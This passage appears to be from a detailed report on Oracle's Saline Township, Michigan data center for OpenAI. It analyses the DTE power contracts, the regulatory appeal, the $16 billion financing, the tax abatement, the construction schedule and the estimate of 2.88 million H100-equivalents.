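DTE argues that its other customers will be better off. A utility's plants and lines cost about the same whether it sells a little more electricity or a little less, so a big new customer can cover part of that cost. DTE estimates that Green Chile would be responsible for about 18 percent of DTE's total costs.

To calculate the savings, DTE starts with Green Chile's payments and subtracts the cost of extra fuel and purchased power, the grid upgrades, additional renewable energy and sales it expects to lose to competing suppliers. The remainder, about $300 million, would go toward costs that other customers now cover. The batteries should not affect the result because Green Chile pays for them separately.

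The MPSC's announcement gives no period for the $300 million. Bridge Michigan reported it as an annual figure, which is more plausible than a total for the whole contract. Spread over 19 years, $300 million would be only about $16 million a year, very little for a customer whose minimum demand charges alone are $228 million.

At $300 million a year, the savings would average about three-quarters of a cent for each kilowatt-hour that DTE's other customers use. DTE would have to pass them on through a future rate case, in which the MPSC sets prices, and other rising costs could easily offset them.

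An annual saving of this size also depends on Oracle using the power. The guaranteed minimum is only $228 million, and the substation and transmission work would take about $65 million of that in the early years, leaving $163 million before DTE pays for any additional renewables. If OpenAI's demand fell and half the computers sat idle, DTE's other customers could still benefit, but by much less than $300 million.

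The cost of renewables is the weakest part of the estimate. Michigan requires utilities to match a share of their sales with renewable energy credits. The share is 15 percent through 2029, 50 percent from 2030 and 60 percent from 2035. If DTE met the 2035 requirement for the campus entirely with new solar farms, it would need:

10.9 million MWh ÷ 8,760 hours × 60% ÷ 23% ≈ 3,250 MW

The 23 percent is a solar farm's average output as a share of its maximum. DTE would need only 443 MW of new wind and solar by 2032 if it used up the credits it expects to save in earlier years. Its savings estimate assumes about 1,800 MW, the midpoint of the two cases. Nobody can know how accurate that assumption is until DTE decides what to build. The MPSC has ordered DTE to compare its needs with and without the campus in its next resource plan, which should make the claim much easier for outsiders to check.

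The environmental groups challenging the approval say it exposes Michigan customers to nearly $500 million in upfront costs, according to Davidson (2026). DTE's own figures are similar, with the substation and transmission work costing about $500 million and the landlord contributing only $40 million. Large users normally pay for their connection if it costs more than an allowance based on their load. Oracle's allowance is about $760 million, well above the substation's cost, so it owes nothing directly. DTE will instead ask to recover the cost through its general rates, which Green Chile also pays.

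Once the campus is at full load, Green Chile's minimum payments will be about three and a half times the yearly cost of this equipment. Before then, if DTE starts charging for the equipment on time but Oracle uses its full 12-month delay, other customers might have to cover up to $65 million for about a year, or less than a fifth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. That would be a subsidy, though a small one compared with the savings DTE promises later.

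Oracle's failure would be more serious. Its minimum payments over ten years total $2.3 billion, far more than the grid equipment costs, but they would be hard to collect from a bankrupt company. The MPSC made DTE responsible for any cost of serving the campus that DTE can't recover from Green Chile, which in principle puts the loss on DTE's shareholders. How well this works depends on whether the MPSC enforces it in rate cases years from now, when DTE's finances might also be weaker.

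### Nessel's challenge

Attorney General Dana Nessel, who represents the public in utility cases, objects mainly to how the MPSC approved the contracts. She wanted a contested case, a trial-like proceeding in which her office and consumer groups could read the full contracts and question DTE's witnesses. The MPSC instead acted ex parte, on DTE's application and without a contested case. It did hold a public hearing on December 3 and received more than 5,500 comments, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel on the MPSC Approving DTE's Application to Service Saline Data* (2025).

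The disagreement is about a sentence of Michigan law that allows the MPSC to approve a change in rates "without notice or hearing" if the change will not increase the cost of service to the utility's customers. DTE used its savings estimate to argue that the contracts met this test. Nessel wanted a hearing to find out whether the estimate was right. If the MPSC can accept a utility's calculation before anyone else has examined it, the law does little to protect customers when the calculation is wrong.

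The MPSC responds that approving the contracts raises nobody's rates, and that it has approved special contracts this way for decades, including for Ford and the University of Michigan. According to Planet Detroit (2025), MPSC chair Dan Scripps said the commission had reviewed all the redacted material. DTE must also justify its costs in later rate cases. Those cases can stop DTE from passing on a particular cost, but by then it is too late to negotiate better terms with Oracle.

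The redactions make it hard to judge who is right about the details. The storage agreement requires DTE to work with Green Chile to keep as much confidential information as possible out of public filings. Nessel says her office has had no chance to verify the collateral and exit terms (Michigan Attorney General, *Attorney General's Efforts to Review DTE Data Center Contracts Rejected Again*, 2026). But the public filing includes the main exit formula and a worked example, so outsiders can check the exit terms more fully than the collateral terms.

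Nessel also objected to DTE's reply to the MPSC's conditions. The MPSC had told DTE to state that Green Chile's payments would cover the costs of serving it, so that other customers would not have to pay them. On January 15, 2026, DTE wrote that "the aggregate revenues generated by the customer" would cover those costs. Nessel argued that this wording would let DTE charge other customers in the early years as long as Green Chile's payments caught up by the end of the contract. She said DTE had made a counteroffer instead of accepting the conditions.

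The MPSC rejected this on March 27, 2026, finding that the wording "does not change or somehow endanger the cost allocations". It also refused to rehear or reopen the case and approved the first batteries without a contested case. Nessel is right that the finding doesn't address her point about timing, since a promise about total revenue can hold even if other customers pay more at first. But based on DTE's figures, the shortfall on the grid equipment should be small and brief.

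Nessel appealed to the Michigan Court of Appeals on April 17, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Files Appeal of MPSC Approval of DTE's Saline Data Center* (2026). She filed her main brief on August 6. The Michigan Environmental Council, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Sierra Club filed theirs the same day and asked for oral argument, as Earthjustice's *Brief of Appellants* (2026) shows. The Great Lakes Renewable Energy Association has its own appeal. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

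If Nessel wins, the MPSC would most likely have to hold the hearing it skipped. The campus could still get power. DTE testified that Green Chile qualifies for the ordinary D11 rate without a special contract. Serving it at that rate would be awkward for Nessel, because the rate lacks the 80 percent minimum and the long commitment that protect other customers.

It would also be awkward for Oracle, because without an approved storage agreement DTE would have no arrangement to pay for the batteries it needs and could offer Oracle a slower increase in power. A ruling in 2027 would come while Oracle was installing computers and using more power. By then DTE should also have the first batteries running and much of the grid work done, so all sides would have strong reasons to keep the power on while they argued over the terms.

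## December 2025 to July 2026: who pays for the buildings and the computers

On December 17, 2025, the day before the MPSC approved Oracle's power contracts, the campus appeared to lose its main investor. Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm that had backed Oracle's largest US data centers, would not fund this one, according to the Financial Times' *Oracle's $10bn Michigan data centre in limbo* (2025). Blue Owl would probably have arranged up to $10 billion and bought a large equity stake, which earns a return only after lenders are paid. Three people familiar with the negotiations said the talks had stalled.

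People close to the deal gave two reasons. Lenders nervous about Oracle's debts and AI spending wanted stricter lease and loan terms, which made the deal less profitable for Blue Owl than its earlier Oracle projects. Blue Owl also worried that the campus would be late. Oracle's shares, already far below their September peak, fell 5.4 percent that day.

Oracle and Related Digital denied that the project was in trouble. Oracle said Related Digital had picked the best equity partner from a competitive group and that talks were on schedule (Bloomberg, *Oracle Says Blue Owl Not in Michigan Deal, Talks on Track*, 2025). Related Digital called reports that Blue Owl had walked away "unequivocally false" (Carmody, *Developers dispute that financing for Michigan data center project is "in limbo"*, 2025).

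All accounts agreed that Blue Owl would not invest, but they differed on who had turned down whom. Both versions could be roughly true if another investor was willing to accept less profit. The Financial Times also reported that Blackstone was in talks to invest, which it later did, so "in limbo" was too pessimistic a description of the equity funding.

The debt was harder to raise. Bank of America was already leading a package of roughly $14 billion in December, according to the bond-trading platform BondbloX, but the package took four more months to complete. Oracle's statement that talks were on schedule referred only to the equity.

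### The April 2026 bond sale

By April 7, 2026, Bank of America was negotiating with PIMCO over the whole $14 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Pimco Said to Weigh $14 Billion Debt Deal for Oracle Data Center* (2026). Newsquawk's *Investors reportedly pushing for a higher yield* (2026) reported that investors were still pushing for a higher yield on April 24, the day of the sale. Related Digital announced the $16 billion financing that evening. The deal closed on April 30, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), the developer's law firm.

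The project company sold $14 billion of senior secured notes that pay 7.5 percent interest and are due in 2045, according to Paul Hastings (2026), which advised the banks handling the sale. "Senior secured" means noteholders have first claim on the campus if the company defaults. PIMCO reportedly bought about $10 billion of the notes. Its law firm, Greenberg Traurig (2026), confirms that PIMCO's funds were the biggest buyer but gives no amount.

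Barbuscia, Mutua and Wong report in *Oracle data centre US$16 bil financing gets over the line* that Blackstone contributed about $2 billion of equity. The $14 billion of notes sold at 98.75 cents on the dollar, raising about $13.8 billion. Together, these amounts nearly cover the full $16 billion. Related Digital's contribution isn't public, but it is unlikely to be large unless the budget was higher than announced.

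KBRA rated the notes BBB, two steps above junk, and their 7.5 percent coupon is high for a bond with that rating. Oracle's own bonds due in 2045 were yielding 6.98 percent earlier in April, according to BondbloX. The Michigan notes sold at a discount and yielded about 7.65 percent, or two-thirds of a percentage point more. On $14 billion, the difference is around $90 million a year, which is roughly the extra cost of borrowing through the project company rather than directly through Oracle. However, Oracle might have had to pay more than 6.98 percent to sell another $14 billion of its own bonds.

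The Next Web's *Oracle needed the world's biggest bond fund* argues that PIMCO had to step in because US banks were unwilling to lend. The article cites the investment bank TD Cowen, which reported that banks were retreating from Oracle's data centers over doubts about demand for AI. American banks did arrange and sell the Michigan notes, but that only required them to find buyers. Holding $14 billion of debt until 2045 is a much bigger commitment, and several banks already held a lot of Oracle-related debt.

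The slow negotiations do not seem to have delayed construction. KBRA puts the start of construction in November 2025, five months before the sale, while Reuters puts it in February 2026, according to Arámburo, in *Related Digital secures financing for $16 billion Oracle data center in Michigan*. The dates probably differ over whether clearing the land counts as construction. Either way, Related Digital was spending before it had the money from the bonds, presumably using equity or short-term credit.

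### Borrowing against Oracle's rent

The project company's only asset is the campus, and its only income is Oracle's rent. It pays for construction with the investors' money. Once the rent starts, the company uses it to pay interest and later to repay the notes. Whatever remains goes to Related Digital and Blackstone.

Oracle has promised to pay the rent that repays the $14 billion debt, and Oracle Corporation guarantees that rent, although Oracle is not the borrower. The Next Web describes investors as lending against the facility's cash flows "rather than the creditworthiness" of Oracle, which is misleading because those cash flows are Oracle's rent.

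The yearly interest is simple to work out:

$14 billion × 7.5% = $1.05 billion

The company pays only interest for the first six years and then repays the principal over about 13 years, according to The Next Web. Equal yearly payments during those 13 years would be about $1.7 billion each. Total interest over the life of the notes would then be nearly $15 billion, slightly more than the amount borrowed.

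KBRA expects the project's income to average 1.14 times its debt payments. At that ratio, the company would need an income of about $1.2 billion a year while it pays only interest and just under $2 billion once it begins repaying principal. The rent Oracle owes the company is not public and may rise more smoothly than this, but by this rough estimate it would be between 7 and 15 percent of what OpenAI might pay Oracle for Saline's computing.

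At a ratio of 1.14, the income would no longer cover the debt payments if it fell by more than about 12 percent. Investors can accept this small margin because Oracle owes the same rent regardless of how many computers are running or how much OpenAI uses them, even if a building is empty.

The thin cushion also helps explain Blue Owl's reported complaint. During the interest-only years, the owners would get about $150 million a year after paying the lenders, or roughly 7 percent on $2 billion of equity. One more percentage point of interest would have cost the company $140 million a year, nearly all of the owners' income. The owners can also profit from the value of the campus once the company has repaid the debt, so 7 percent is not their whole return. But Blue Owl was aiming for as much as 25 percent on the Abilene campus, according to the Financial Times.

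Leasing lets Oracle get a $16 billion campus without raising the $16 billion itself, and it spreads out Oracle's payments. But it does little to make Oracle look less indebted to an analyst who reads the notes to its accounts. S&P added $260 billion of future lease commitments to its measure of Oracle's debt, PPC Land reported.

### Who loses if OpenAI or Oracle stops paying

If OpenAI pays late, Oracle takes the loss first. OpenAI's bill for Saline might be $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion a month, so one missed monthly payment would cost Oracle at least as much as the landlord pays in interest in a year. Oracle would also have spent billions of dollars on computers, which the bonds do not fund.

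The landlord and its lenders would lose nothing as long as Oracle paid, but investors still watch OpenAI. Oracle's bonds fell on April 28, four days after the sale, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed internal targets for users and sales. The new Michigan notes "widened marginally", according to Treasury & Risk (2026), meaning that investors wanted a slightly higher yield to hold them. The small move suggests that they thought Oracle could absorb a weak year at OpenAI.

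A longer problem at OpenAI would leave bondholders dependent on Oracle. OpenAI's contract with Oracle probably ends in 2031 or 2032, and the project company would not begin repaying principal until about April 2032. The company would therefore still owe bondholders the whole $14 billion when OpenAI's current commitment ends. Bondholders are counting on Oracle to pay rent for another 13 years after that, whether or not OpenAI remains a customer.

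KBRA describes Oracle's rights to terminate its leases as limited. Oracle's rent during the original lease terms should be enough to repay the notes without any renewal. If Oracle stopped paying, the landlord could sue Oracle Corporation under the guarantee, so Oracle's shareholders would bear the loss for as long as the company could pay.

The bondholders' serious risk is an Oracle bankruptcy. US law allows a bankrupt tenant to abandon a lease and limits the landlord's claim for future rent to at most three years' worth. Courts have applied the same limit to guarantors. Holders of Oracle's own bonds could claim everything Oracle owed them. Investors therefore have good reason to want a higher yield on the Michigan notes than on Oracle's bonds, even though both depend on Oracle.

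If Oracle went bankrupt, Related Digital and Blackstone would lose their equity before the bondholders lost anything. The bondholders could then take over the campus and find another tenant. If that tenant paid 30 percent less than Oracle, the rent would cover only about 80 percent of the debt payments, based on KBRA's ratio. That would leave a gap of over $200 million a year, even in the interest-only period. A shortage of powered data centers could keep the rent much higher. But the bankruptcy would probably come during a collapse in demand for AI computing, when other operators would also have empty buildings.

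In July 2026, S&P lowered Oracle's credit rating from BBB to BBB-, one step above junk, though Oracle was still far from bankruptcy. S&P called OpenAI a "key credit risk", according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*. OpenAI accounted for about half of Oracle's $638 billion in contracted business. If OpenAI failed, Oracle would have a lot of unused capacity and, unlike Amazon, Google or Microsoft, little computing work of its own to use it for.

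KBRA had warned in May that it could lower its rating of the Michigan notes if Oracle's credit worsened. A lower rating would hurt investors who wanted to sell, but it would not raise the cost of Saline's buildings, because the interest rate is fixed until 2045 and the project company already has the money. Oracle's weaker credit was more of a problem for the computers, which Oracle still had to raise money for.

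### Financing at Oracle's other campuses

Oracle used outside landlords for its other OpenAI campuses too. The Abilene campus has a 15-year lease, and its owners borrowed from one large bank.

| Campus | Known financing | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | About $3 billion of equity and $10 billion of debt | Blue Owl and a JPMorgan loan |
| Texas and Wisconsin | $38 billion of debt | A package that banks assembled |
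| New Mexico | $18 billion of debt | A package that banks assembled; Blue Owl backed the project |
| Saline Township | $14 billion of debt and about $2 billion of equity | Bonds led by PIMCO; Blackstone and Related Digital |

The Next Web adds the last three rows to get $72 billion of partner debt, but that total includes the Michigan equity, and the debt alone is $70 billion. The $38 billion package presumably covers Vantage's two campuses, in Shackelford County and Wisconsin. If it does, and if both companies' published capacities refer to IT power, Vantage's campuses have about $16.5 billion of debt per gigawatt, compared with $14.2 billion at Saline. Saline therefore doesn't look unusually expensive to build.

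Saline's owners put up about 13 percent of the project's known financing as equity, meaning their own money, compared with about 23 percent at Abilene. Saline's lenders would therefore start losing money sooner if the project failed. Equity shares this small aren't unusual in this kind of deal. Blue Owl's financing of a Louisiana data center for Meta was only about 8 percent equity. But Meta is a much stronger borrower than Oracle, which makes the small share at Saline more striking.

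A person familiar with Oracle's deals told the Financial Times that the company's leases have tougher terms than those of Amazon and Microsoft, because landlords prefer customers with more experience and fewer speculative projects. The fixed rent dates at Saline fit this description.

Financing Saline with bonds is an advantage for the schedule. Bank construction loans often last only a few years, so the owner has to find new lenders after the building opens. Saline's owner has fixed its borrowing costs for 19 years. To get these terms, it went through four months of difficult negotiations and accepted a high interest rate.

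### From $4.8 billion to $43 billion

Published estimates of the project's cost rose ninefold between October 2025 and July 2026. Most of the increase is the cost of the computers, which the early estimates did not include. The table compares each estimate with the campus's 988 MW of IT power and 1,383 MW of facility power.

| Estimate | Date | What it covers | Cost per GW of IT power | Cost per GW of facility power |
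|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.8 billion | October 2025 | The project as valued at the time of the township settlement; probably buildings only | $4.9 billion | $3.5 billion |
| $7 billion | October 2025 | The campus as publicly announced; probably buildings only | $7.1 billion | $5.1 billion |
| $16 billion | April 2026 | Development and construction, without computers | $16.2 billion | $11.6 billion |
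| $37.4 billion | May 2026 | Epoch AI's estimate for buildings and computers | $37.9 billion | $27.0 billion |
| More than $43 billion | July 2026 | Oracle's valuation of the whole project for its tax application | $43.5 billion | $31.1 billion |

The early $4.8 billion figure is too low for finished data center buildings of this size. Epoch AI usually estimates land, buildings and utility works at $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which would put Saline at about $11.9 billion without computers. The early figure may have left out much of the electrical and cooling equipment, or may just have been a bad estimate. The $7 billion figure in *Michigan Secures 'The Largest Economic Project in History' From OpenAI, Oracle* (Ticong, 2025) is also too low.

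The increase from $7 billion to $16 billion is harder to explain, because neither figure includes computers. Part of it is probably financing costs. The company owes $1.05 billion of interest a year from the day the notes closed, but Oracle's rent starts later, so a year or two of interest likely comes out of the $16 billion. KBRA also says about 12.4 percent of the budget is contingency, money set aside for unexpected costs, which is another $2 billion if the budget is $16 billion. These two items account for up to $4 billion of the $9 billion increase. The rest must come from a wider scope or higher prices, but Related Digital has not published a breakdown.

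Epoch AI's $37.4 billion total uses the same standard costs, not what Oracle is paying. Replacing its $11.7 billion for everything except computers with the actual $16 billion financing gives $41.7 billion, within a few percent of Oracle's $43 billion. Epoch AI's total is therefore lower than Oracle's mainly because the buildings cost more than it assumed.

On these figures, Oracle needs about $27 billion for the computers, compared with the $16 billion that other investors provided for the buildings in April. The computers will also wear out or become obsolete much sooner than the buildings. If Oracle spread their cost evenly over five years, it would come to $5.4 billion a year, several times the likely rent.

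A common rule of thumb is that an AI data center costs $50 billion per gigawatt. Stargate's original $500 billion plan works out to exactly that, and OpenAI's running totals in October 2025 work out to about $56 billion per gigawatt. Saline costs $43.5 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is 13 percent below the rule of thumb, or $31.1 billion per gigawatt of facility power, which is 38 percent below.

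Part of the reason may be that Saline doesn't have its own power plant, which a developer would have to include in the initial cost, and that Oracle will pay for the batteries over time instead of as part of the $43 billion. The rule of thumb is also very rough, and companies have an incentive to round up when they announce investments. The $43 billion is probably a better guide to Saline's cost because Oracle gave it to officials who were deciding how much tax it should pay, and an inflated figure would have been awkward to defend.

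### The tax break

Oracle applied to Saline Township for a 50 percent cut in its property taxes for 12 years. *Saline Township to vote on 12-year tax break* (Braddock, 2026) reports that the request covered real property, such as land and buildings, and personal property, which includes computers. Oracle rather than Related Digital would get the benefit, because Oracle pays the campus's taxes under the leases.

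The local tax break would cut Oracle's annual tax bill for the campus from about $294 million to an average of $147 million, according to Bridge Michigan's *Massive data center wins local tax break* (2026). Over 12 years, Oracle would save about $1.8 billion, or 4 percent of the project's $43 billion value.

The 2025 consent judgment required the township to grant the tax break, so the board had little freedom to refuse. Gardner (2026), in *As data centers grow in Michigan, officials ask*, reported that the tax break appeared to be the largest local tax abatement in Michigan's history. The board was due to vote on July 8, 2026, but postponed the decision after residents packed the meeting, according to Lee (2026), in *Saline Township board delays vote on Oracle tax abatement*.

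On July 14 the board tried a compromise, unanimously approving the 50 percent cut but applying it only to the first $4.8 billion of the project's value (Lee, 2026, *Saline Township board approves Oracle tax abatement*). Board members argued that they had agreed to a project of that size in 2025. The cap would have reduced Oracle's savings from $147 million a year to less than $20 million. The board also added a clawback that would let the township recover the unpaid taxes if Oracle didn't finish the project or run it for all 12 years.

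Related Digital objected that the vote conflicted with the consent judgment. Three days later, the board voted 5–0 to remove the cap. The township's attorney had warned that keeping it would violate the judgment and could make the township owe damages and legal costs, Planet Detroit (2026) reported. Oracle got the full tax break on the project's $43 billion value, according to *Saline Township reverses course, gives full tax break to Oracle* (Meerschaert, 2026). It is unclear whether the clawback survived the second vote.

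The best argument for the break is that even half of Oracle's tax bill is a lot of money for the area, and far more than farmland on the same site would produce. Township documents listed expected yearly payments of $105 million for state and local education and $27 million for Washtenaw County. In December 2025, Oracle (2025) had promised only $8 million a year for area schools and at least $1.6 million for the township. The later figures are much larger mainly because the project's estimated value had grown.

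That argument assumes that Oracle would not have come without the tax break, which is doubtful by July 2026 because Related Digital had already started building and investors had lent $14 billion. Oracle could reasonably reply that it signed its leases expecting the township to keep the promise it made in October 2025. Even then, $147 million a year was only about 1 percent of what OpenAI might pay for the campus's computing. DTE's ability to supply 1.4 GW quickly was worth much more to Oracle, so Oracle probably would have come for a smaller tax break.

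Critics also question whether this type of tax break suits data centers. Michigan created it to attract manufacturers with many employees, while Related Digital expects a little over 450 permanent jobs on the site. The yearly savings come to about $327,000 per job, or about $75,000 if the 1,500 other jobs that the developer expects elsewhere in the county are included. Such estimates of indirect jobs are hard to check.

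Michigan also offers data centers an exemption from its sales and use taxes. At the 6 percent rate, the exemption would be worth about $1.6 billion on $27 billion of computers, nearly as much as the local tax break over its full 12 years. Oracle would get the exemption when it bought the computers, and could get it again when it replaced them if the campus still qualified.

In August, Kathryn Haushalter, the neighbor who had tried to intervene in the zoning case, and her lawyer, Ellis Boal, asked the Michigan State Tax Commission to reject the local tax break (Meerschaert, 2026, *Attorney challenges Saline Township tax break for Oracle's data center*). Under Michigan law, only property in an industrial development district can get the tax break, and a township must hold a public hearing before it creates a district. Boal says the township never held the hearing.

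The township had scheduled a hearing on the district for September 10, 2025, the night it rejected the rezoning. After that vote, its attorney told the board that it no longer needed the hearing, according to Michigan Advance's *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break* (2026). The board created the district on October 15 as part of the settlement. Boal cites a provision of the settlement that required a hearing, so the township would have difficulty arguing that the settlement replaced it.

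Boal also argues that the township can't fix the mistake now. A company must apply for the break within six months of starting construction, and Oracle's application gives February 6, 2026 as the start date. If the township held a hearing and created a new district, Oracle would have to apply again, and the deadline would have passed. The existing application could also be late if the commission accepted KBRA's November 2025 start date, depending on when Oracle filed and whether early site work counts as construction.

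It is unclear whether the commission has ruled. If it sides with Haushalter, Oracle could owe an extra $147 million a year. That would add more than 10 percent to its likely rent in the early years, but it would almost certainly be less than 3 percent of the combined yearly cost of rent, power and computers.

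## December 2025 to September 2026: construction progress and the computing the campus will add

Crews began clearing land across the Saline Township site on December 4, 2025, two weeks before the MPSC approved Oracle's power contracts. In satellite images, Epoch AI saw clearing continue at all three building sites on January 20, 2026, but on March 12 it could make out groundwork for only one building. The developer was clearing land in late 2025 and building in early 2026, which helps explain why KBRA and Reuters gave start dates three months apart. Pitcock had written in December that full construction would start in the first quarter, so the project was roughly on time as of March.

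The companies held a ceremony at the site on June 1. That day, OpenAI wrote that "we broke ground" in *Building the infrastructure for the Intelligence Age in Michigan* (2026), and Oracle announced that all the buildings were under construction and the first was "nearing completion". Oracle counted more than 700 workers on the site, who had logged over 300,000 hours.

By "nearing completion", Oracle probably meant the building's frame, walls and roof. Most of the electrical and cooling equipment goes in after that, and the building could hardly have been ready for computers less than twelve weeks after the image that showed groundwork. At the Stargate campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin, crews were working on foundations in mid-February, and more than five months later two buildings were about half roofed, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin*. The first building at Abilene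 took 13 months from land clearing until it looked almost finished from above.

Seven hundred people working 40 hours a week would take about 11 weeks to work the 300,000 hours logged by June, so most of that labor probably came after mid-March, as the satellite images suggest. Oracle's *AI Data Centers* puts the total at one million hours of union work as of September 24, 2026. The additional 700,000 hours in 16 weeks equals nearly 1,100 people working full time, so the site got much busier over the summer.

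*Saline Township Data Center Largest Construction Project in Michigan* (Buck, 2026) reported more than 2,500 tradespeople at the site in early July. That figure is almost certainly the number of construction jobs the companies expect over the whole project. If 2,500 people had worked there full time from July 8, they would have logged more than a million hours by September 24, not counting work done before July.

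Since March, nearly all the public evidence of progress at Saline has come from the companies. Epoch AI's latest image of the campus dates from March 14, though it has images of Shackelford from September and of Wisconsin from July. The hours show that many people are working there, but not how far along each building is.

### When the campus could be running

Oracle said in June that the first buildings were "on schedule for delivery to Oracle", but neither Oracle nor Related Digital has published the delivery dates, so outsiders can't check the claim. It also doesn't cover the months Oracle needs after delivery to install and test the computers.

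Other reported dates refer to different stages. ENR's *Oracle's $16B Michigan Data Center Secures Financing as Power Contracts Face Appeals* gives a target for the end of construction. Bridge Michigan expects the complex to be complete at the end of 2027 and operations to start in early 2028. According to Buck, the developer also expects to have the campus "up and running" in early 2028.

| Date | Source | What should happen |
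|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | DTE's contract | The campus starts drawing power |
| Fourth quarter of 2027 | ENR | Construction ends |
| December 2027 | DTE's contract | Full power, if Oracle doesn't use its right to delay |
| Early 2028 | Bridge Michigan, Buck | The campus operates |
| December 2028 | DTE's contract | Full power, if Oracle uses its whole 12-month delay |
| December 31, 2028 | Epoch AI | All three buildings are fully operational |

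Epoch AI has no evidence that Oracle plans to use its right to delay, so the late date does not mean the project is behind schedule. The three buildings are unlikely to start on the same day, since Oracle opened the buildings at Abilene one or two at a time over more than a year.

Past projects suggest an earlier finish. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, about SoftBank's Texas site, puts the median time from land clearing to 1 GW at two to two and a half years. Counting from December 2025, Saline would reach 1 GW between December 2027 and June 2028, a range that includes the companies' early 2028 target. The range may be a little optimistic because Epoch AI dates each milestone to the earliest point at which it expects a site to have reached it. Epoch AI also considers delays more likely than speedups, so it added a year to its estimate for Milam County.

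Oracle's work at Abilene gives a second way to estimate the date. Epoch AI thinks Oracle needed about three months to fill the first building there with 50,000 chips. By the summer of 2026 Oracle was going much faster, delivering 131,000 chips to Abilene in one quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. Abilene needs 824 MW of IT power for 400,000 chips, or about 2.06 kilowatts per chip, so Oracle's best quarter there added around 270 MW. At that rate, filling Saline would take:

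988 MW ÷ 270 MW per quarter ≈ 3.7 quarters, or 11 months

DTE's schedule has power rising from January to December 2027, so Oracle would have to match the pace of its best quarter at Abilene for almost a year to keep up. It could do that only if it had a building ready to fill in January. If Oracle received its first building in mid-2027, it would fill the campus by around the middle of 2028. If it had to wait until construction ended in late 2027, it would finish in late 2028, close to Epoch AI's date. Newer racks draw more power each, so they might shorten the work.

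Mid-2028 seems the best guess for when the whole campus will be running, though it could be much earlier or later. Abilene's first building took 16 months from land clearing to full operation, and Epoch AI expects Shackelford's to take about 24. Saline's first building could therefore be fully running in April 2027 at Abilene's pace, or in December 2027 at Shackelford's. April looks ambitious because each Saline building will need about 330 MW of IT power, more than three times as much as a building at Abilene.

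Oracle seems to expect Shackelford to come first. On Oracle's September 2026 earnings call, co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk called Shackelford "our next gigawatt-scale campus", Constellation Research reported. According to Epoch AI, five buildings there had roofs by September 4, and crews appeared to be installing cooling equipment at three of them.

### From megawatts to 2.88 million H100-equivalents

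Epoch AI expects Saline to hold the equivalent of 2.88 million H100 chips. It calculated this figure from the power contract, not from a chip order or a plan of the computer halls.

Epoch AI converts DTE's maximum load into 988 MW of IT power, then estimates which chips Oracle will install. For sites that open soon, it looks at each company's recent chip purchases and assumes that a chip enters service about one quarter after its sale. For sites years away, it extends the trend in how much computing the leading chips do per watt.

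Once it has a chip in mind, it estimates the number of chips like this:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside the AI servers. IT overhead covers the rest of the computing equipment, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14. For Nvidia's GB200 generation, the two together come to about 1.74, so a chip rated at 1,000 watts needs 1,740 watts of IT power. If Saline's equipment has a similar ratio, only about 570 of the 1,383 MW that DTE supplies would reach the AI chips, and cooling, networking and everything else would take the other 59 percent.

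At the chips' peak speed, Saline would perform 5.7 sextillion 8-bit operations per second, as many as 2.88 million H100s. The power needed for each H100-equivalent is:

988 million watts ÷ 2.88 million = 343 watts

Epoch AI's assumption about efficiency works out to 343 watts per H100-equivalent at Saline. Abilene, where Oracle has already installed chips, needs 809 watts per H100-equivalent, so Epoch AI is assuming that Saline's chips will do about 2.4 times as much computing per watt. A single 2028 chip will likely draw far more than 343 watts and count as several H100s.

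The same division gives 343 watts at the New Mexico, Wisconsin and Milam County sites, which Epoch AI also expects to be finished at the end of 2028. The estimate for Saline is therefore the site's IT power multiplied by a forecast for the whole industry, and contains no information about the chips Oracle plans to use there.

The table shows what happens to the result when one assumption changes.

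| Assumption | IT power | Watts per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate | 988 MW | 343 | 2.88 million |
| Very efficient cooling (ratio of 1.2) | 1,152 MW | 343 | 3.36 million |
| Less efficient cooling (ratio of 1.5) | 922 MW | 343 | 2.69 million |
| Chips like those Epoch AI expects in Shackelford's first five buildings | 988 MW | 454 | 2.2 million |
| Chips like Abilene's | 988 MW | 809 | 1.2 million |

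The choice of chip matters much more than the cooling. Saline is unlikely to use the same chips as Abilene, because Oracle planned to deliver its first systems with Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, in the fall of 2026. The Shackelford row is more realistic. Epoch AI assumes 454 watts for buildings that open there by March 2028 and about 336 watts for those that open later.

If Related Digital and Oracle meet their early 2028 target for Saline, Oracle will have to buy its chips earlier, and the campus may hold about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, a quarter fewer than the 2.88 million Epoch AI projects. But it would start work up to a year sooner. OpenAI would probably prefer that, since it has often complained of having too little computing. In practice the change would be more gradual, because Oracle would fill the buildings over many months and could put newer chips in the last ones.

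Epoch AI's usual margin of error is a factor of 1.4 in either direction, but the upper end is too high for this site. Multiplying 988 MW by 1.4 gives 1,383 MW, the entire contracted load, which would leave no electricity for cooling. Dividing by 1.4 gives 706 MW, or about 2.1 million H100-equivalents, which is possible if Oracle contracted for more power than it needs.

DTE forecasts that the campus will use 10.9 million MWh in 2028, an average of 90 percent of its maximum load. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance. At 80 percent, Saline would use 9.7 million MWh. DTE either expects Oracle to run its computers unusually hard or is overestimating its sales to the campus.

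### Saline among the seven US sites

The table combines Epoch AI's April 2026 survey of the Stargate program with its newer estimates for individual sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* contain the largest updates.

| Site | IT power | Facility power | H100-equivalents | Main power source | Land clearing or construction began | Projected finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
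| Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1.2 GW | 1.0 million | On-site gas and grid | May 2024 | November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 1,400 MW | About 2.0 GW | 3.6 million | On-site gas | August 2025 | November 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 1,750 MW | Up to 2.45 GW | 5.1 million | On-site fuel cells | October 2025 | End of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 902 MW | 1.3 GW | 2.6 million | Grid | January 2026 | End of 2028 |
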